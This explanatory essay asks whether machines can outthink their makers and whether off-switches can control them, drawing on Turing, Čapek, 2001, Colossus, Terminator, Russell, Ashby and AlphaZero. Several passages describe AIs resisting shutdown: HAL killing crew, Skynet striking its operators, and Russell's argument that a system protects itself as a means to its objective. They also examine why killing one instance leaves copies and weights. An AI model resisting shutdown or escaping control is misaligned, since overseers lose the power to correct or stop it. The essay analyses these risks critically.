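# Can machines exceed their makers' intelligence, and would an off-switch keep them in check?

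## Stories of machine takeover and the two questions behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving theorems, translating or writing programs. People were asking two questions about such machines before the field had a name. The first is whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and the second is whether they could then keep it in check by switching it off or cutting its power.

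"More intelligent" can mean two very different things. Narrow surpassing means that a system does better than its makers at one kind of task. Nobody disputes that this happens, since a pocket calculator does it with arithmetic. General surpassing means that a system does better than its makers at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some people doubt that the phrase makes sense. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" describes nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably beat people at holding a string of digits in short-term memory. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because people allow them to. The reply is a good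 one, because one kind of mind can end up in charge of another even if no common scale ranks them.

In the second question, an off-switch is any way for people to stop an AI system, from ending a program to cutting a building's electricity. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. Takeover is the extreme case, in which machines hold decisive power and people cannot take it back.

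### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper set out the theory of the general-purpose computer, raised both questions in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* It was the first of his two talks for the BBC, which broadcast it on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. Turing (1951) mainly defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, but he also said that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this with the possibility of the pig or the rat overtaking humanity, which worries nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought that if machines overtook humanity at all, they would almost certainly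 do so within a thousand years.

Russell quotes this passage because "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply he hears from AI researchers. He remarks that Turing raised the idea without putting much faith in it. Turing's words alone don't fully support that remark, because he never said the switch would fail. He granted in half a sentence, for the sake of argument, that it would work, and then turned to the blow to human pride.

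The other talk supports Russell's reading better. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) described a machine that starts out simple and learns. A schoolmaster teaches it through a typewriter keyboard and has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The mechanic who built it keeps it running, and if he suspects a fault he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lesson. These people therefore have complete physical authority over the machine, yet Turing did not invoke that authority in the talk's last paragraph. He thought that once the method had got going, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, as Samuel Butler had described in his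 novel *Erewhon*.

Turing's "therefore" assumes that machines more intelligent than people would take control, but he didn't explain why. Such a machine could still obey orders, or stop when someone cuts the power. Turing's readers have never agreed on how seriously he meant the conclusion. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed it in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff"; others read it as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who felt sure of their rank. Storytellers had been inventing explanations for machine takeover for decades before Turing, and they continued after him. Most of them also had to decide how to deal with the off-switch.

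### What happens to the switch in the stories

Butler's version is the oldest. He first tried the theme in a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius, as he recalled in a later preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller visits a country that has already had its argument about machines. A professor there had written a treatise arguing that machines would supplant the human race and come to have a kind of life as far above that of animals as animal life is above that of plants. The treatise persuaded the Erewhonians, who destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure reached "after a series of compromises", and forbade all further invention. Their law treats anyone who breaks the ban as having typhus, which it counts among the worst crimes.

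Butler meant to be funny, but his is the only one of these stories in which people switch the machines off in time, while people still hold all the power and the machines have done no harm. They also give up a great deal by doing so. The traveller rides into town along a level road that used to be a railway, and he worries about carrying a watch.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) gave English the word "robot" and gave stories of machine takeover most of their conventions. In it, an island factory makes Robots, artificial workers of flesh and skin, for the whole world. When the Robots revolt, the managers are not especially worried, because they hold old Rossum's manuscript, the only account of how to make a Robot. One of them calls it their trump card, since the Robots cannot replace themselves without it. Domin, the head of the factory, expects to sail away with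 it and be dictating terms within a month.

The plan is well thought out for an off-switch, but it fails because Domin's wife, Helena, has burnt both copies of the formula that morning, hoping to end the factory and get everyone to leave. The epilogue shows that withholding the formula would have worked slowly in any case. After a year of Robot rule, eight million Robots have died and the rest expect to be gone within twenty years, but they have already killed every human except one builder, who does not know the formula.

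The besieged managers in the play also depend on electricity to defend themselves. They run current through the garden railing, and it kills the first Robots to touch it. A lamp on the table stays lit as long as their own people hold the power station. Whoever holds the station controls the switch, and the Robots capture it. The lamp goes out, and the Robots are in the house within minutes.

The managers also misread the warnings. Domin had seen signs of danger six months earlier and ordered a warship as a precaution, but he told his wife nothing about the danger. On the day of the revolt, the mail boat arrives exactly on time, and the managers drink to it because they think a working timetable means humans are still in control. But the boat is run by Robots, which are very punctual, and it carries only leaflets calling on Robots everywhere to kill all mankind.

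In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a piece of equipment, but the two astronauts on duty can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if it proves to be mistaken. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them, along with three colleagues in hibernation, and tries to lock the other out. The survivor forces his way back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by pulling out its memory modules, but by then four of the five crew are dead.

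In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer deliberately built without an off-switch. The computer is sealed inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can interfere with it, since a deterrent is weaker if somebody can turn it off. But the seal also keeps out the builders. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles, which forces the governments to restore it.

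Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, is the example of machine takeover people usually have in mind. The first film (1984) says little about why it turned on humanity. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by launching missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will destroy them.

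Viewed as engineering, these plots share three requirements for an off-switch, which apply whether or not the machine is a villain. The machine must not stop people from using the switch, the switch must reach everything that is running, and people must notice the danger and act while acting still helps. HAL and Skynet break the first condition, and Colossus breaks the second. Čapek's managers fail on the third before they fail on anything else.

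### What the stories add, and what the worry needs

Hatred is the most obvious addition to stories of machine takeover, but Čapek's play, which gave the world its murderous robots, also contains an explanation of the disaster that doesn't depend on hatred. Dr. Gall, the factory's scientist, confesses that he secretly altered the Robots to make them more irritable, and he believes that they now hate everything human. His colleague Busman replies that Gall altered only a few hundred Robots, about one for every million ordinary ones, so the alteration can hardly matter. Busman instead blames the number of Robots. The company made far more of them than there were people because customers kept ordering them, and some day the Robots were bound to be the stronger side. The Robots' leader later explains the killing in much the same way, saying that they had learnt everything and could do everything,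 and that it had to be.

Stories also tend to include an awakening. Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular moment, and Gall says of his Robots that they have "ceased to be machines". This conflates two separate things, whether a system has experiences and what it does. A chess program will take your queen whether or not it has experiences. Russell similarly argues that a machine needs no wish to stay alive in order to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

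A machine does not need a body to act in the world if it can operate other machines, move money or persuade people to do things for it. The killer robot has a body because an actor has to play it on stage. Turing's learning machine had no hands or feet and communicated through a typewriter, and HAL and Colossus have no limbs of their own either.

Lastly, these stories put the danger in one place, which suits the plot because it gives the hero somewhere to go. HAL can be disconnected from inside its memory room with a screwdriver, and Colossus is housed inside a mountain. *R.U.R.* is again the exception, because its Robots are in every country and even work in kitchens.

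The serious worry about machine takeover depends on three premises, all of which must hold at once. The system must be good enough at planning, persuasion, programming or science to get its way against people who are trying to stop it. It must pursue goals that differ from ours. And it must have the means to act, whether through computers, accounts, factories, weapons or people. Turing skipped these premises when he wrote "therefore". A highly competent system that shares its makers' goals is simply a good tool, and a system with strange goals but no means to act on them poses little threat.

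The claim that a machine's goals may differ from ours is weaker than the claim that it would hate us. People who build a system have to specify its goals in some form, and Russell argues that they cannot do this completely and correctly. The machine has no reason to protect anything they leave out. Russell relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

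Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thinks this is confused. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell accepts that the machine might understand this very well, but says it would not necessarily care, because its goal does not mention the things it harms. Russell's reasoning is valid, and it shows that a competent machine with bad goals is possible. But thought experiments about cars or paper clips cannot show how often real training methods produce one.

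Of these stories, *R.U.R.* is the most instructive about how machines could take over, because people had already given its Robots most of what they needed. The Robots worked everywhere, and the governments of Europe had taught them to fight. When they revolt, they seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and the people on the factory's island learn of it only afterwards.

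### "That is science fiction"

People often dismiss fears of machine takeover by saying they come from films. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a large expert report on AI, said that, unlike in the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or ...". Russell complains that the report offers neither argument nor evidence for this. The words "race" and "robots" also come from the stories. Without them, the sentence claims that superhuman AI is probably impossible, which has nothing to do with movies and needs its own argument.

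Other versions of the dismissal are stronger. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", as if any clever machine would want to depose its masters. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has said that AI systems will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people build such things in. These are fair criticisms of the Skynet story. Being good at solving problems doesn't make a system resentful, and anyone whose estimate of the danger rests on resentment should lower it. But neither remark addresses a system that causes harm without resentment, while doing what it was built for. LeCun's does bear on whether such a system would defend itself, but Russell's reply about objectives answers it, because a system can protect itself as a means to its objective even if nobody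 built in an instinct to do so.

People who call machine takeover "science fiction" sometimes mean only that it is a long way off. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the event will happen. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act. He also rejects the Mars comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas huge resources already go into making AI more capable, with very little thought about what happens if that succeeds. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

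The dismissal is therefore a fair objection to the hatred, awakenings, marching robots and single lair, which are in the stories because drama needs them. It neither refutes nor supports the claims about competence, differing goals and means to act, because the fact that something has happened in a film is no evidence that it cannot happen. Turing described a similar argument in 1950, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that machines cannot think.

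Today's AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including stories of machine takeover. Some researchers suspect that the systems imitate the machines in those stories.

### The trouble with "kill switch"

The films' picture of a single machine in a single place survives in the term "kill switch", which news reports and draft laws use for a way to shut AI down. On a factory floor, a kill switch is a red button that cuts the power to one press, with an operator standing beside it. Applied to AI, the term suggests one machine with one plug and somebody within reach of it. That describes HAL fairly well, but it describes an AI system of 2026 badly because of what such a system consists of.

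At the centre is a model, a program whose behaviour is trained by its developers rather than written line by line. They start with a very large set of numbers that govern how the program turns an input into an output. They run the program on many examples and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the results. The resulting file of numbers is called the model weights, and anyone who has it and enough computers can run the model.

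The largest models usually need a data centre, a building that houses thousands of computers with their power supply and cooling. Each running copy of a model is called an instance. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, even in different buildings, much as thousands of people can play the same song at the same time.

A model on its own only produces output, such as text. It becomes part of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task, when people connect it to ordinary software that acts on its output. If the output is a command to run code or send a message, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The model then produces the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

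Given those parts, pressing the red button could mean several different things. Ending one instance leaves the others running. Ending all of them leaves the weights, which the owner can use to start new ones. If the owner deletes the weights, any copy that someone else has made will still run on that person's computers. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Messages it sent stay sent, and a program it installed on another machine keeps running. Helena, by contrast, could destroy Rossum's secret by burning it, because there were only two copies and she had both.

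The metaphor usually gives false reassurance, but it can also make stopping an AI system sound more desperate than it is. Operators routinely end instances, and nothing dramatic follows. The question "Can we switch it off?" is easy to answer for one instance on a computer that its owner controls, but it gets harder with each additional copy, tool and owner.

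## The argument that nothing can exceed its maker

Many people have thought that the answer to the first of Turing's two questions is obviously no. They argue that a machine's abilities must all come from its builders, so it cannot be more intelligent than they are. The idea is much older than computers, and some very able people have defended it.

René Descartes gave the argument its most general form in his *Meditations* (1641), where he claimed that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. In his example, a stone can only come from something that already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used the principle in a proof of God's existence, arguing that his finite mind could not have produced its idea of an infinite being. The principle alone does not rule out a machine more intelligent than its builder, because Descartes was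 ranking things by how fully they exist, and a machine and its builder are both finite things. To rule out such a machine, one must also assume that intelligence is a perfection that a thing can receive only from a cause with at least as much of it, which is the point in dispute.

The argument from design also infers the quality of a maker from the quality of the product. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He argued that its parts fit together for a purpose, so someone who understood its construction must have made it. Plants and animals are far more intricate, he held, so they must have had a far greater maker. He also considered a watch that could produce other watches, and thought this ability would only make its first designer more impressive, because the design would still need a source.

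Ada Lovelace brought the idea to computing in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) quotes her as saying that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could follow an analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

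Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, put the argument most bluntly. He wrote in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it occasionally malfunctions. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage. Samuel was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had argued in the same journal in May that machines can outdo their designers. Wiener's main example was a checkers program that Samuel had written and that had learned to beat him. Samuel therefore cannot have meant that a program never plays better than its author.

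### Counting the information

A mathematical version of Samuel's sentence is true. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in a string of symbols x by the length of the shortest program that prints it, written K(x). A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

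Now suppose that a program p, running on an input d, prints x. Then

K(x) ≤ |p| + |d| + c

where |p| and |d| are the lengths of the program and the input in bits, and c is a small overhead for marking where one ends and the other begins. The proof takes a sentence: the program together with its input is already a description of the output, so the shortest description cannot be much longer. A closed program, one with no input, can therefore never print anything that contains much more information than the program itself, however long it runs.

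Chess shows that a limit on K is not a limit on skill, so the argument does not settle the matter in Samuel's favour. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program for perfect play needs to be hardly any longer. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the move with the best result that the opponent cannot prevent. Perfect play therefore has nearly the same K as the rules. Yet nobody knows whether White can force a win, because the program would never finish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games, assuming a thousand possibilities for each move and reply and forty such pairs in a game. K does not measure skill at chess because it leaves out the computation needed to find the moves.

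In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe rightly concluded that somebody was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He also wrongly argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* recounts that he contrasted chess with arithmetic, where the results follow inevitably from the data. But the best moves in chess follow just as inevitably from the rules, though nobody has time to work them all out.

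In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing traced the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the same mistake, the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. A puzzle elsewhere in the paper shows that this is false. It asks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone can understand the condition completely, but few people will see at once that the answer is 81. Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

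Some of Turing's other replies to Lovelace are weaker. He reported that machines often surprised him, but dice can surprise people too, and he conceded that a critic would attribute the surprise to his own mind. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them. This treats people and machines alike but does not show that either originates anything. His stronger reply was to agree with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew of. She had no evidence that those machines could learn or think for themselves, and she did not claim to have proved that no machine could.

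### Ashby's chess player

The formula has a second gap, which is the input. A designer writes p, but the world can supply d, and the formula puts no limit on how much a machine takes in. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, built his case on this in a 1952 paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*

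Outplaying someone is harder than beating him. A machine might beat its designer because he was tired, or because it checked the same moves he would have, but faster and without mistakes. To outplay him, it would need a better strategy than any he had given it. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a collection of Ashby's papers, restates his question as whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Proponents of the argument from design consider it self-evident that a machine cannot.

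If the designer writes down all the good moves he knows, the machine can be no better than his list, as Principia Cybernetica Web points out in its account of Ashby's idea. He should instead let a random source propose ways of playing, most of them bad and some that he would never have thought of. The machine tries them and keeps the ones that win, a test the designer does understand. After enough games, the surviving way of playing depends on thousands of results that he never saw. It contains more design than he supplied, and the extra came from the machine's experience. According to the introduction's summary, the true designer is the person together with the environment.

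Nothing here breaks the mathematical limit, because the random proposals and the results of the games are both inputs. Turing had even noted how slowly information arrives this way. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A win or a loss is therefore worth at most one bit. But a million games can bring in a million bits, and the designer has to write the test only once. (A program that practises against itself, as the game-playing system AlphaZero did, gains mainly by computation.)

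Ashby himself accepted that a closed system cannot improve on itself. The essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* explains his later argument that a machine with fixed rules cannot change its own organisation. If an outside input changes the rules, the machine has not reorganised itself, and if the source of that input is counted as part of the machine, the larger machine again has fixed rules. Ashby could agree with nearly everything in Samuel's sentence and still expect a machine to outplay its designer, because a machine can also receive input from sources other than its designer.

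### How a little selection produces a lot

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) argues that intelligence can come from a random source if the ideas it produces are then selected. Producing ideas is easy. A child who doodles for long enough will write down a correct trigonometric identity, and Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the same equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will write down false equations just as readily. With some mathematical training he stops writing those, so he becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby thought that people wrongly admire geniuses for generating ideas, which anyone can do, when their rare gift is rejecting the bad ones.

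Selection can grow in stages, much as a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling the coal that powers it. In Ashby's example, a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. Choosing one of two is a one-bit selection. His secretary then selects Green too, by finding his number among the 50,000 in the directory. This is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. A designer who chooses what counts as success is like the man, and the machine that searches for a success is like the secretary.

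Ashby had built a small machine on this plan, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes of components and four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. Whenever the needles moved away from the centre, the machine changed the settings inside the boxes, drawing on a table of about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles returned and stayed there. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would succeed. According to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), he credited the machine's novelty entirely to this random reshuffling, not to any inner urge to change. The homeostat proves the principle, but on a task far simpler than chess.

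The serious difficulty is time. A machine that tests possibilities one by one will usually run out of time long before it finds a good one. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. That gives 100^1000 combinations, far too many for even a much faster machine to search this way. But if each component can be tested separately, there are only 100,000 tests, which take little more than a day at one a second. It also helps if small changes have small effects, because the searcher can then improve a solution step by step. The training of modern AI models relies on this. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would also divide into parts that can be tested separately, but he claimed only that the possibility was still open.

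So the designer does not need to know the solution, but he must supply a source of variety, a connection to the problem, a rule for keeping what works and, above all, the test. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, an essay on Ashby's relevance to today's AI industry, says that people must be able to recognise a solution when they see one. Recognising a solution is often much easier than finding it, as with a crossword, but it is not always easy. Ashby's own sample test for a good society required fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine could pass it with a society that nobody would want to live in, since the test does not cover liberty, health or anything else. This is Russell's point again that a machine can be good at pursuing its objective and still have the wrong objective.

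### Minds from a process without one

Evolution is the largest known case of Ashby's method. Mutation and the mixing of genes supply variety, which survival and reproduction then test. No part of the process understands what it is making, yet it has produced people, who understand a good deal. The index to Ashby's notebooks at ashby.info lists chess and evolution side by side as "information amplifiers". Anyone who accepts this account has to give up the general principle that a product cannot be more intelligent than what produced it. Paley could reject the account, and so can anyone who thinks a designer guided the process. But much of the force of his argument came from the lack of any other explanation for why an animal's parts suit its way of life, and Charles Darwin supplied one in 1859.

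Evolution shows that intelligence can come from something without it, but it took billions of years and used the whole surface of the planet, so it leaves open whether people can repeat the feat in a reasonable time. Turing had estimated that sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write an adult mind by hand if none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred to write a simple program like a child's mind and teach it. The program's structure would correspond to heredity, changes in the program to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing thought this process could be faster than evolution because the experimenter could see why a version had failed and choose the next change accordingly. He also expected that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the machine, so he found it strange to insist that it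 could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that machines would think. His paper and Ashby's remove a reason for believing it impossible, though later critics have offered others.

### Newer versions of the ceiling

One of them comes from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent logical system of sufficient power contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true for any given machine, so people can always do something that the machine cannot. Turing had already answered an argument of this kind. He observed that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that each particular machine is proven to have. He also pointed out that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all,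 because another machine may be cleverer.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most ambitious recent case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a single system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The human brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its long history and does not settle into stable averages. No mathematical model can predict such a system accurately enough to be useful in engineering. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a model that accurate. So nobody can build such a machine, let alone one more intelligent than people.

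William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second but mostly offer evidence for the first, such as surveys of existing techniques and their failures. Mathematicians do sometimes prove that a task is impossible, as Turing did when he showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. When Landgrebe and Smith consider whether mathematics might one day provide a new kind of model, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

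Rapaport's second reply is stronger because it would hold even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about complex systems. A machine does not have to copy a brain to do what a brain does, and it does not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable, and it makes more sense to compare how many serious accidents each causes. People are also complex systems in a complex world, and they manage with partial and often mistaken models of it. Rapaport suspects that partial models may even be necessary, since a creature that took account of everything would never act.

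Landgrebe and Smith answer that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Rapaport treats this as a claim about how long the computation would take. A simpler reply is that errors in weather forecasts grow this way too, and forecasters deal with them by starting again from new observations. A machine that keeps observing the world can correct itself in the same way. Landgrebe and Smith also claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably already gave such replies in 2023, though he maintains that processing language is different from understanding it.

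Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, made a more limited complaint with two co-authors in 2012. They criticized belief in an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave people far behind. They argued that people who believe in it do so on faith, because they can neither derive it from premises that are certain nor support it properly with observations, though they did not say it would never happen. They pointed out that one can consistently suppose that human minds are more powerful than any ordinary computer, in which case computers would never catch up. But consistency does not make the supposition likely, and nobody has found a person who can reliably do what such a mind could. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge replied that proof from premises that are certain is of little use outside mathematics.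 People planning for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

Bringsjord's complaint is fair against anyone who claims to know that an intelligence explosion will come, or when, but it gives no reason to think there is a limit on what machines can do. His group also proposed as a milestone a machine that could write a program to compute a simple function given in mathematical notation. AI models now do this routinely, which is evidence about their programming ability but doesn't prove that an explosion will happen.

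Maguire and colleagues doubt that the question is well posed. They prove that no finite number of questions can establish what a sealed box computes, because some other function would always have given the same answers so far and would give a different one later. They therefore want philosophers to stop asking whether machines can match human intelligence and to ask how useful machines are at particular tasks. The proof is correct, but it applies just as well to an examiner testing a student. It is a reason not to read too much into test scores, though people can still compare performance. Maguire and colleagues do so themselves when they note that none of the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could have hoped to beat Lee, let alone their own program.

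### The aims that a maker hands on

The exchange between Wiener and Samuel was about control as well as ability. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) objected to the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, because people took comfort from it and inferred that a machine must always remain open to human interference. His counterexample, the checkers program, chose its moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces lost and freedom to move. It periodically stopped playing to work out which weights best fitted its record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it was clearly better than its programmer. The programmer had supplied the factors, but the program had worked out the weights, which Wiener counted as original.

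Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the completely effective control of the people who make them. This is too strong, because Samuel could lose every game to his program and still turn it off. Wiener's argument about speed is better. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but too late to stop it. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory's off-switch works the whole time, but he doesn't know in time that he should use it.

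Samuel answered that a machine has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", as quoted by Today in Science History. He wrote that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many people would accept that they are mechanical without concluding that their will is an illusion. But even if Samuel was right that machines get all their aims from their makers, they could still pursue those aims better than their makers can. His own checkers program got its aim of winning from him, and it played better than he did.

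Samuel's position also offers less safety than he seems to have thought. Russell's machine avoids the off-switch only to achieve its objective. That is a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, and it requires neither magic nor will. Samuel also assumed that the programmer specifies the aims in advance, as he had done himself in a game with fixed rules. Developers who train a model today choose the examples and the test of success, and then have to study the finished system to find out what it pursues.

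## How systems come to outperform the people who made them

Developers can build a system with skills they lack. They can let it practise on tasks where a computer can check the result, or train it on the work of many people. A system can also outperform its makers by working faster and running as many copies. These methods have different requirements and fail for different reasons, so a system can be far ahead of people in one area and behind them in another.

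### Practice in board games

Samuel's checkers program, which Wiener used as his counterexample, took the first route. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features of a position that might matter, but didn't tell it how much each feature mattered or even whether the feature was good or bad. He also withheld standard openings and other expert advice, because he was studying how machines learn.

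Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up its weighted features. It then chose the move with the best outcome that the opponent could not prevent. The program learned by changing the weights, but it could judge its scores only by the same scoring formula. Samuel got round this by using the fact that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. If a position looked better a move later than it had at first, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

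The program practiced by playing against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost a few games, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments had stopped improving its play.

Over the first 28 test games, the program went from extremely poor play to what observers called "a better-than-average player". It still could not win a winning endgame with two kings against one, and bad moves by its opponents often misled it. Samuel had to write the list of 38 features himself because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also set by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good; with the opposite rule, the program would have become better and better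 at giving its pieces away.

Nearly sixty years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dropped the list of features. Earlier versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, first trained on thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that received only the positions of the stones and began with random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had also surpassed AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

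Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Their program, AlphaZero, contains a neural network, a model whose weights start out random. The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search then explores many continuations, guided by the network, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks its moves using π and plays to the end, where the result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

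(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part of the formula shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as its first guesses move closer to what the search found. (The full formula has one more term, which keeps the weights from growing too large.) The next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. As in Samuel's program, looking ahead corrects a quick judgement, but here the network also learns which features of a position matter.

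AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The training was more intensive than four hours suggests, because 5,000 specialised processors were generating practice games the whole time.

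Self-play works so well partly because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner and is therefore always the right strength. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and have little idea which of his moves were good.

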